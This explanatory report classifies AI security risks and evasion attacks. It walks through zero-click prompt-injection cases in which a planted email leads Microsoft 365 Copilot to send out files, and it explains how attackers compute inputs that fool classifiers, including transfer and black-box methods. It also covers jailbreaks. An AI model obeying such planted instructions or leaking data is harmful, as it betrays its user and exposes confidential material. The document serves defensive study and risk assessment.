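# Security vulnerabilities and adversarial attacks as a category of AI risk

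## What a security risk of an AI system is

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, give up information or stop working. Attackers can exploit the system's inputs, its training data, the model itself or the ordinary software around it. Researchers demonstrated attacks on the training data of computer-worm detectors in 2006 and of spam filters in 2008, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial attacks between 2021 and July 2024.

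Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read the worker's mail and files and answer questions about them. A stranger sends the worker an email with hidden instructions to collect confidential files and pass their contents to an outside server. The worker never opens the email, but later asks the assistant to summarize the week's messages. The assistant reads the stranger's email along with the others, follows the instructions, and sends the contents of the files to the server.

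A very similar attack was possible in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three routes for it that were found by Cato AI Labs, a research group at the security company Cato Networks. All three were "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the email waited in the inbox until the user made an ordinary request, and the data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November 2026.

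A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. In the example, from the day the company switched it on, the assistant could not reliably tell its user's wishes from text that a stranger had written, and it had a way of sending data out. An *attack* is a deliberate attempt to use a vulnerability, which the stranger makes by writing and sending the email.

The *trigger* is the event that turns an existing weakness into harm, and it is external when it comes from outside the system and its operator. In this example, the arrival of the email, an external event, is a better candidate for the trigger than the worker's request for a summary. Nothing leaks until the worker makes that request, but workers ask for summaries every day without harm. The *onset* is the time between the trigger and the first harm. Here it lasts until the worker next asks for something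 that makes the assistant read the message, which could be a minute or a week.

An *incident* is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. By that definition, ReLeak is a set of three vulnerabilities with no known incident. Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato knows of no affected customers. Some may still have been affected, because someone who never opened the email would have had little reason to look for a leak.

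An *AI security risk* is the chance that someone exploits a weakness in an AI system, or in what it depends on, and causes harm. Vassilev and colleagues also count the severity of the outcome as part of the risk. A flaw that exposes the payroll is therefore a greater risk than an equally exploitable flaw that exposes the canteen menu.

The words "or in what it depends on" matter because an AI system can leak data through a flaw in the software around the model. Writing about EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in the same Microsoft product, the software developer Simon Willison named three conditions that together let an assistant leak data: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Each is an ordinary feature of a useful assistant, and the last has more to do with the surrounding software than with the model. One of the protections that failed in the ReLeak case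 was part of that software, a documented block on outbound traffic from the closed environment where Copilot runs code. Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower scope, which leaves attacks on the platforms under an AI system to traditional cybersecurity. That makes sense for a catalogue of machine-learning attacks but suits a risk assessment less well, since the loss of files is the same whichever layer failed.

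### How a model comes to have weaknesses

These systems are mostly neural networks, which use large sets of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Developers train a network by starting with weights that are often random and adjusting them step by step until the outputs on example data come close to what they want. They do not write the rules that the network follows. Inference is running the trained model on new inputs, and deployment is the period in which people use it. An attacker with access to the training stage may tamper with the data or the weights, while one who gains access only later has to attack through inputs or query the model to learn what it contains.

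*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a language model is usually trained in more than one stage. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of examples to turn it into something like a usable assistant. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product, so a weakness in one widely used model can appear in many products whose makers had no part in creating the model.

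Developers can usually predict what ordinary software will do, at least in normal use, but nobody can do this reliably for a trained model, even when a new input closely resembles the ones in training. Many models also answer the same question differently on different tries. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

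Predictive and generative systems give an attacker different targets. A predictive system takes an input and returns a label or a number, such as whether an email is spam or whether luggage contains a weapon. The attacker typically wants the wrong label. A generative system produces text, images or code, so an attacker can benefit from many more kinds of failure, such as a slanted summary or a leaked document. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker uses text to make the model follow their instructions.

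An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, a browser or a code terminal. Rescorla describes how it works as a loop. Software called a wrapper sends the user's request to the model, with a list of available tools and what each does. If the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs it and returns the result to the model, without telling the user. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Booking a meeting might take two turns, one to look up when people are free and one to send the invitation.

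The loop lets text from strangers enter in the middle of a task, after the user has stopped watching, and lets a bad output become an action instead of just text on a screen. The potential harm depends on the assistant's tools, which range from looking up a calendar to running any command on the user's computer. Adding a tool takes little more than a description of what it does, so an assistant can gain new powers without anyone retraining the model or reconsidering whose text can reach it.

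### What security protects

Computer security has long grouped its aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) applies all three to AI.

Confidentiality means that restricted information reaches only people and programs with permission to have it. Neural networks memorise parts of their training data, and researchers have recovered large chunks of it, word for word, from production chatbots. Integrity means that a system performs its intended function and that nobody manipulates it or alters its data without permission. An attacker who changes a stop sign so that a vehicle's vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign has broken the integrity of the model's output, even though the model's weights are unchanged. Availability means that authorised users can use a system when they need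 it. An attacker can threaten availability with "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. Enough of them could leave other users waiting.

One attack can break more than one of these properties. In the email example, the visible loss is confidentiality, but the stranger first had to make the assistant do something other than its job, which is a loss of integrity. It helps to record both, because removing the route by which data leaves protects the files but doesn't stop the assistant from obeying strangers. A stranger could next have it put a false payment request into the morning summary.

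### AI as target and AI as weapon

Using AI to attack others is easily confused with attacking an AI system, but it doesn't require anyone to do the latter. A criminal who has a chatbot write a fraudulent letter, or has a model search a company's software for flaws, is using AI as a weapon. The model does what its user asks, and the victim may not own any AI. Rescorla considers current models very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and thinks the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

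Attacks on AI systems and misuse of them overlap in jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A criminal who needs a jailbreak attacks the model first and then uses it as a weapon. Vassilev and colleagues call this goal "misuse enablement" and list it alongside the three traditional kinds of violation, whereas Qi and colleagues treat a jailbreak as a breach of the integrity of the model's safeguards. If the criminal instead downloads a model with public weights that never refused such requests, the harm to the victim may be identical, but there is no attack on an AI system to prevent. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but Rescorla argues that for open models the effort has to go into limiting the downstream effects of misuse.

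An AI system can also be both a target and a weapon when an attacker manipulates a person's own assistant into acting against that person. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their AI assistants. The emails carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malicious software. They also contained hidden text that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the person had overlooked it. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign, so this is evidence that attackers are trying the method, but not of how often they succeed.

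To decide whether a case belongs under AI security risk, it is more useful to ask whether someone exploited a weakness in an AI system, or in something it depends on, than to ask who the final victim was. By this test, the jailbreak and the two-reader email belong, but the fraudulent letter does not if the chatbot was allowed to write it.

### Safety and security as disciplines

An assistant might also send the payroll to the wrong person with no stranger involved, because it confused two colleagues with the same surname, and the loss could be as bad as in an attack. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long handled accidents and hostile acts separately, with different experts and rules, and Qi and colleagues explain how this division applies to AI. In their account, the aim of safety work is to prevent harm that a system might do to its surroundings, and most of it has dealt with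 accidents. People working on security assume that malicious outsiders exist and try to protect the system from them.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether noise has changed anything. This works well against noise but not against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the receiver needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that the attacker lacks.

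An attacker also changes how often a failure happens. Qi and colleagues point out that a one-in-a-million accidental failure may happen every time if an attacker controls what leads to it. If a company's assistant mishandles one message in a million and receives 10,000 messages a day, chance alone would produce the failure about once every 100 days. An attacker who has found the right message can produce it repeatedly on the same day. The one-in-a-million rate is correct for accidents but has almost no bearing on how often an attack will succeed.

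The same contrast appears in how developers train models. The loss, L(x), measures how wrong the model is on input x. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of L(x) over typical inputs. Adversarial training, a standard defence against altered inputs, adjusts them to keep the worst-case loss, max L(x′), small, where x′ ranges over every version of x that the attacker could make within set limits. This often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A hospital that trained its scan-reading model this way might get a system that is harder to fool but makes more mistakes on unaltered scans, so the two disciplines can conflict.

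An attacker who meets a defence also looks for a way round it, whereas noise on a line does not change when someone installs a checksum. ReLeak is a fair illustration, although the people searching were researchers. Faisal recounts that about a year after exposing EchoLeak, the same team got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection by three further routes. Security researchers therefore tend to place little trust in a defence once a single attack designed with it in mind gets through.

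That standard can be too harsh if applied to everything. Refusal training does reduce accidental harm from language models, and Qi and colleagues want it judged separately for ordinary users and for determined attackers. They also discuss a related dispute over jailbreaks, in which critics say that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb is too naive to be dangerous, so the jailbreak hardly matters. The reply from a security perspective is that the safeguard was supposed to hold and did not, and that the same failure will matter more in a more capable model. Both sides can be right, because the vulnerability is real but its current severity may be low.

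Whether "safety" includes security matters in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for medical device safety, but in 2014 it still had to issue separate guidance to get manufacturers to consider cybersecurity. In AI, some authors count resistance to attack as part of safety and others treat the two as separate, so a document about "AI safety" may or may not cover attacks by hostile outsiders.

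Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. Lin and colleagues separate the fields by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and intentional attacks to security. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016, as an example of what can happen when casual users feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. It would be hopeless to work out what each of those users meant by it, but it is easier to establish whether they chose their inputs to make the system misbehave. If they did, the event counts as an attack, even if they meant it as a joke.

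## How risk classifications place attacks on AI systems

Published classifications of AI risk differ in where they place attacks on AI systems. A few have a category for them. Others put them under misuse, treat them as one kind of unreliability, or have no obvious place for them. Much of the difference arises because the people who built these classifications were answering different questions.

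Five questions are enough to classify most cases: what was harmed, who caused the harm, whether they intended it, where the trigger was, and how quickly the harm followed. Researchers have worked out the first three in some detail. The last two are the basis for the common description of attacks as "external" and "fast", but they are much less well established.

### What was harmed

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, is the fullest attempt to combine existing classifications. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026) searched for documents that classify AI risks across many sectors. They screened 7,945 records and read 91 in full, of which 43 qualified. Expert recommendations later brought the total to 74. The team copied 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording where they could.

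The team sorted the risks by trying to fit them into an existing classification, changing it where they did not fit, and repeating the process until the categories needed no more changes. For kinds of harm, they started with a much-cited 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Attacks on AI systems were among the most common risks that fitted none of its six areas, which included discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. The team therefore added subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". It is now one of 24 subdomains in seven domains, and shares the domain "Privacy & security" with leaks of personal information.

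Subdomain 2.2 covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, software development tools or hardware. Exploiting them could lead to unauthorized access, data breaches or manipulation that makes a system behave unsafely. The longer description includes flaws in machine-learning libraries and graphics processors, as well as poisoning and jailbreaks. This scope is wider than the one Vassilev and colleagues chose for NIST, and it fits the email assistant better. A weakness belongs in 2.2 even if no one has exploited it, so ReLeak would have qualified before Cato's researchers found it.

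The boundaries of the category are less clear. Subdomain 2.1, on privacy, includes prompts written to extract private data from a model, which are attacks in the ordinary sense. Subdomain 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness, includes failures from both hostile inputs and noise. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but their coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each risk. An assessor working on one system can also record a second subdomain.

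The subdomain numbering also differs between the published paper and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In the paper, cyberattacks carried out with AI are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3, while the website reverses the two. Subdomain 2.2 has the same number in both, but citing other subdomains by name as well as number avoids confusion.

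In the Repository, 34% of the documents mention a risk that belongs in 2.2, compared with 60% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The 34% figure shows how often general lists of AI risks include security. It is poor evidence that researchers neglect attacks on AI systems, because the team excluded documents about a single category of risk, which would rule out a reference work devoted to attacks, such as NIST's.

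Slattery and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where it seemed necessary. The team has not formally tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same category, so nobody knows how often two outside assessors would agree that a case belongs in 2.2. The database also leaves out likelihood, severity and how risks interact. Readers can use it to find a name for a risk and see how others have described it, but not to decide which of two risks deserves attention first.

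*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), which presents a classification for people who audit AI systems, instead criticizes the Repository for listing causes, mechanisms and harms side by side, as if they were the same kind of thing. For example, the description of Subdomain 2.2 includes a flaw in a graphics processor, which is a weakness; a jailbreak, which is something a person does; and a data breach, which is a result. This mixing is hard to avoid in a catalogue assembled from other people's lists. An assessor should still separate weaknesses, actions and results, because one breach may involve several weaknesses, and counting each as its own risk would make the system look worse than it is.

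### Who caused it, and whether they meant to

The Repository's second classification sorts risks by cause along three axes. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk by a decision or action. *Intent* records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each axis also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way. Most of the other entries gave too little information or did not describe a risk.

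Attacks differ considerably from neighbouring risks on these axes. The coders attributed 78% of the risks in subdomain 2.2 (security) to humans and 5% to AI systems, and they marked 75% as intentional. In subdomain 2.1 (privacy), they attributed 60% to AI systems and marked 55% as unintentional. The same data may be lost in both subdomains, but in the typical privacy case a model reveals it by accident, while in the typical security case a person makes the model reveal it.

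These percentages describe how 74 documents presented risks. They are not counts of events, so they do not show that three-quarters of security failures are deliberate.

About 14% of the risks in 2.2 are marked as unintentional. The category includes weaknesses as well as attacks, and people rarely create weaknesses on purpose. For example, a programmer may mistakenly accept faulty code from an automated tool, and an attacker may later exploit it deliberately. Whether a risk counts as intentional therefore depends on whether the assessor is coding the weakness or the attack. For an event that has already happened, it makes more sense to code the attack and note the origin of the weakness separately for whoever has to fix it.

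The entity axis is also hard to apply to the email example, because a stranger wrote the instructions but the assistant collected and sent the files. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems acting together, and that assigning them to one or the other is a simplification. Here "human" is the better code, because without the stranger's message the assistant would have written an ordinary summary.

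The code "human" covers insiders as well as outsiders. An employee who corrupts the training data and a stranger who does so through a public website would receive the same three codes (human, intentional, pre-deployment), even though the company would investigate them in very different ways.

The timing axis records whether a risk occurs before or after deployment, not how long harm takes to arrive. The coders placed 58% of the risks in 2.2 after deployment and 23% before it, with the rest spanning both or unclear. If an attacker poisons a model during training, the case gets the same code whether the first harm comes an hour or two years after release. The axis is also becoming harder to apply, as Slattery and colleagues point out, because developers now retrain and update many models while people are using them.

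### Where the trigger lay

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) is a precursor of the causal axes and introduced the word "external" to this literature. It classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by cause (internal or external). External causes are divided into those that are on purpose, by mistake, or from the environment. The two stages and four causes give eight pathways, lettered a to h.

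Attacks fall under two of these paths. Deliberately supplying bad training data belongs to path a (on purpose, before deployment). Hacking into a working system and altering it belongs to path b (on purpose, after deployment). Yampolskiy gives the example of a hacker who reverses a single plus or minus sign in the goal of a system built to cure cancer, so that it tries to cause as many cases as possible.

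"External" has a broad meaning in this grid. Internal causes are changes that an AI system makes to itself, and everything else is external, including developers' errors. A programming mistake is on path c or d. A cosmic ray that flips one bit in a memory chip is on path f, so it counts as external and very sudden, although there is no attacker. Sabotage by an insider is also external, and Yampolskiy lists a programmer, a tester and a janitor as possible saboteurs. Under this report's narrower definition of an external trigger, neither the programming mistake nor the janitor's sabotage would count.

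The grid also does not separate attacks on AI systems from attacks made with them. Slattery and colleagues illustrate path b with a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. This puts that person on the same path as the hacker, although only the hacker exploited a weakness in an AI system.

Later researchers have had trouble with the internal and external columns. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) reprints the grid with the environment under internal causes, while the original puts it under external ones. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) uses a smaller version that leaves out both headings and keeps only "on purpose" and "by mistake". The MIT team started from Yampolskiy's grid and tried to code risks as internal or external, but its coders found it hard to define the "cause" of a risk, since intent and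 timing seemed to be part of it. The team replaced "cause" with "actor", then changed "actor" to "entity" after an outside expert objected that the word blurred the difference between an agent and a tool, like calling a gun an actor in a shooting.

The best-known database of AI risks has no code for an external trigger because people who tried to apply the idea could not do so consistently. It is still useful to record that a trigger came from outside, because the company then knows that its own staff could not have prevented the event by behaving better that day, and that the same outsider may be trying other companies. But this works better as a separate note on a case than as a test of whether the case counts as an attack. A rule that attacks must be external would exclude sabotage by an employee, which is an attack by any sensible standard.

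### How fast the harm followed

None of the classifications so far measures how quickly a risk arrives. The nearest source for the idea is general risk management, where people who plan for floods and epidemics have long sorted hazards this way.

The United Nations' disaster-risk office, UNDRR (2017), defines a slow-onset disaster as one that emerges gradually, such as drought or sea-level rise. It defines a sudden-onset disaster as one triggered by a hazardous event that emerges "quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a critical infrastructure failure. People describe attacks on AI systems in very similar terms, combining speed with a triggering event. Their description probably comes from UNDRR's definition, though this is inferred from the wording and not documented.

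Because the definition uses "or", harm can qualify by being unexpected even if it isn't quick. For example, a backdoor may lie unused in a model for a year and then cause harm when nobody is looking for it. That harm wouldn't be quick, at least if time is measured from when the attacker planted the backdoor.

British officials draw a similar line between acute and chronic risks. The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks, which the Cabinet Office describes as discrete events requiring an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually weaken the economy, the community or national security. A separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 of them.

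In a February 2026 written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said that the 2025 register refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. When the government updated the register in July 2026, the seven new risks included a range of cyber threats, Defence Online (2026) reported. Both classifications can apply, because dependence on AI grows slowly while a particular attack happens at a particular time. A hospital that relies more each year on an assistant that strangers can manipulate has a chronic problem, and it also has an acute one when somebody manipulates the assistant.

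Some disaster researchers reject the distinction. They argue that even when a hazard is sudden, the disaster is not, because every disaster grows out of vulnerability that built up beforehand. An earthquake takes seconds, but the badly built houses it destroys may have stood for decades. The argument also applies fairly well to AI systems. The email assistant's weakness, for example, existed before the attack. The distinction is still useful for deciding how quickly to respond, because once the stranger's message is in the inbox, responders need to know whether the files will be sent out in a minute or in a month.

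Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, is a good test of whether AI researchers have taken up speed as a criterion, because it sets out to describe risks by their properties instead of sorting them into boxes. It uses seven dimensions:

- intent: deliberate or not
- competency: whether harm comes from a model doing something well or from its failing
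- entity: human, AI or both
- polarity: one agent, or several interacting
- linearity: a direct chain of causes, or feedback loops and cascades
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others
- order: a direct effect, or a consequence of some earlier effect

Chin's dimensions do not include speed, which is surprising because two of the six risks Chin examines are "sudden loss of control" and "gradual loss of control". The sudden version involves one agent and a direct chain of causes, while the gradual version involves many agents and feedback loops. Those differences may well explain why one is faster, but they aren't measurements of time. The dimensions are also not always easy to apply. For example, Chin describes the order of gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion but as first-order in the summary table. The European Union's code of practice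 for general-purpose AI, which Chin mentions in passing, does include "high velocity" among the traits for selecting risks, but that trait describes risks of many kinds.

One of Chin's historical examples shows why it is hard to classify risks by speed without a fixed starting point. On 6 May 2010 US share indices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. An investigation traced the fall to one large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it. Chin uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the move to automated trading had taken years. The crash can accurately be described as fast or gradual, depending on the starting point. If onset is measured from the trigger to the first harm, the crash counts as fast, and the years-long move to automated trading has to be considered separately.

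### Where other classifications put attacks

Frameworks place attacks differently partly because they are organized differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks and found four ways of organizing them: by what can go wrong, by stage of development, by where the risk originates, and by ethical principle. A framework built on principles such as accountability has no obvious category for a poisoned dataset, even if its authors take security seriously.

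Their own taxonomy is of the first type. Its "Security and Misuse" category covers attacks specific to AI, ordinary system security, and harmful misuse. Accidental failures go under "Reliability", because checking whether a system works under expected conditions takes different skills from imagining how somebody might try to break it. The team found at least one close or exact match for the security category in 11 of the 18 frameworks, so listing security as an AI risk is fairly common, though its position varies.

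Vassilev and colleagues draw the same line more sharply in the NIST reference work, which covers only attacks and excludes failures that occur without an adversary. It would leave out an assistant that sends the payroll to the wrong person because of a shared surname, but would clearly cover one that sends it because a stranger told it to. The work describes attacks in detail, and Vassilev's slides on its revision list agents and supply-chain attacks among the updates. It is the best of these schemes for identifying the kind of attack, once someone has established that an attack occurred.

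Other schemes put attacks under misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a chapter on misuse with sections on biological risk, cyber risk, autonomous weapons and "adversarial AI risk", the last of which is the longest. Grouping these risks makes sense because a malicious person is behind each one.

The drawback is that the remedies differ. Chin rates "cyber offense", meaning attacks carried out with a capable model, as intentional and competent, because the model does its job well for a malicious user. In the email example, the model fails because it can't distinguish its user's wishes from a stranger's. Chin's measures against intentional harm include "know your customer" checks, in which a company finds out who is using its model. These might catch a criminal who signs up to write malicious software, but they wouldn't stop the stranger, who never logs in.

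Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme for risks from advanced AI has the same problem. Its four areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise among many actors with no single one at fault). They differ mainly in who, if anyone, intends the harm, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. A jailbreak fits misuse easily because the user intends the harm. Indirect prompt injection fits less well because the user is the victim and a third party intends the harm. An assessor could extend "misuse" to cover anyone who gets instructions into the model, or could classify the assistant's obedience as a mistake. Both choices are defensible, so two careful assessors could easily disagree.

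The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate class for attacks on AI systems. The MIT coders assigned none of the risks in the 2025 edition to subdomain 2.2.

This does not necessarily mean that the report treats attacks as unimportant. Weak security can be seen as something that makes other risks worse, rather than as a risk in itself. On this view, a jailbreak matters because of the weapon or fraud it makes possible. That works reasonably well for jailbreaks but badly for the email assistant, where the theft of the files is the whole harm. The separate histories of safety and security that Qi and colleagues describe may also have played a part, since a writer trained in one field may not think to give the other its own heading.

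### The email assistant under three schemes

Coding one case under several schemes shows how far these differences go. The table applies three of them to the email assistant.

| Scheme | Where the case goes | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Subdomain 2.2; human, intentional, post-deployment | One |
| Eticas taxonomy (Galdon Clavell and colleagues) | "Security and Misuse" for the manipulation; "Privacy and Confidentiality" for the leak | Two |
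| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Partly malicious use, partly malfunction | None of its own |

If a stranger's text got an AI assistant to reveal confidential material, the MIT scheme would count one risk and the Eticas taxonomy would count two. The MIT coders had to give each risk one subdomain, and 2.2 fits best because its definition already includes data breaches that result from an exploited weakness. The Eticas taxonomy is for planning tests, and it splits a risk whenever assessing it would take two different methods. One test would check whether a stranger's text can redirect the assistant, the other would check how readily the assistant reveals confidential material, and a company could pass either and fail the other.

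A privacy test can also resemble an attack. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate their method with published results for an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers placed email addresses in the model's context and tried to get it to reveal them. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example, and 84% after three. The taxonomy classifies this test under privacy, although the examples are meant to overcome the model's reluctance, as an attacker would try to do. Whether this counts as a privacy or security risk depends far more on what the auditor wants to measure than on what happens inside the model.

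The International AI Safety Report differs from the other two because its classes describe broad sources of harm, and this case has two. The stranger's intent points to malicious use, although the stranger acted through somebody else's assistant. The case also suggests malfunction, because the assistant did something its owner did not want, but it would not have done so unprompted. If a government department divided work by these classes, the teams for criminal misuse and unreliable systems could each reasonably assume that the other had the case.

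It is therefore safer to keep the answers to the five questions next to whatever label a scheme supplies. For the email assistant, all the answers are already clear except the onset. None of the three schemes has a field for it, so an investigator would have to get it from the mail server and network logs.

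## Attacks through the inputs of a running system

The stranger in the email example only had to send the assistant something to read, and never touched its training data or weights. Attackers use inputs in four main ways: to make a model misclassify something, get past its refusals, redirect it with their own instructions, and run up its computing costs.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks.

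Both groups treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from an input x and looks for a set of changes d that makes the model's loss L (its measure of error) as large as possible, without changing any single number in the input by more than a small amount ε:

maximise L(x + d), with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε

To solve this, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising each number in the input would raise or lower the loss. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights and lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, cuts any total change larger than ε back to ε.

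A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose an airport scanner takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a weapon if the total score is above zero. The weights are 0.02 in size on average, some positive and some negative. A bag with a weapon scores 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.0. The bag now scores −0.5 and passes. A change of 0.01 is two or three steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, which few people would notice.

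Random noise that moved each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction would typically shift the score by only about 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, because most of the effects would cancel. The attacker's change shifts the score a hundred times as much because every pixel's change moves it in the same direction. A scanner could therefore pass every test with grainy images and still miss this bag.

Although neural networks are not linear, many respond almost linearly to very small changes in their input, so similar calculations work on them. Vassilev and colleagues give another explanation, that networks learn to rely on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person.

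Attackers can also use physical objects. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers. These changes have to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting, so they are usually visible. When attackers alter malicious software to evade detection, the program still has to run.

Criminals seem to make little use of mathematical methods of attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The limit ε matters when a person might look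 at the input, but nobody looks at the input in many automated checks.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in the scanner example had white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its weights. Anyone has this access to a model whose weights are public. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers.

Black-box attacks are slower but often practical. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can change the input slightly, see how the score moves, and estimate the gradient. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the intended one, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. An operator can make these attacks harder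 by hiding the scores and limiting the number of queries, but this also affects legitimate users who want the scores or more queries.

Those limits help much less if the attack transfers. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses white-box access to it to find an input that succeeds, and then tries that input on the real target. The target's operator may see only the one successful query. Transfer often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Researchers evaded an email protection system from the company Proofpoint in this way, using a copy they had trained.

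An attacker may need to know how a whole system behaves as well as how to fool a single model. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a self-driving car that uses different models while keeping its lane, passing, slowing down and parking. In each state the attacker has some probability of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the car acts as it normally would. To make the car stop, the attacker only has to fake a small obstacle if the car tends to brake for obstacles, but has to fake a blockage across several lanes if it tends to drive round them.

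The best move in one state can therefore depend on weaknesses in models that the car uses only later. This is early work on a simplified car, with known probabilities and no road test. Still, it gives assessors a reason to be wary of adding up test results for separate components, because a weak model may be harmless in one design but decisive in another.

### Defences against evasion

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Developers generate these inputs during training by attacking the current version of the model, and stronger attacks produce a more resistant model. The method lowers accuracy and requires a lot of computation. It also protects mainly against the kinds of changes developers thought to include, so a model trained on faint pixel changes may still fail when an attacker uses a sticker.

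A certified bound is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. For the linear scanner, the sizes of the weights add up to 200, so no change smaller than 1.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0075 per pixel can bring the bag's score down to zero. Formal verification tries to prove similar bounds for neural networks by reasoning about every input within the limit at once. It works on fairly small networks, but the computation required rises steeply with network size, and the methods support only some of the operations that networks use.

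Randomised smoothing works on larger models. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the vote only by a limited amount. In the standard version, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class takes at least a share p of the votes, the answer is safe against any change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the safe length is about 0.32. The attacker's change to the bag image has a length of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0, so the proof would not cover it. More noise would extend the proof to larger changes, but it would also obscure the image and cause more mistakes on unaltered images.

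Detecting altered inputs has proved no easier than resisting them. Vassilev and colleagues review work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods and Tramèr later showed that detecting such inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Separately, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Jailbreaks

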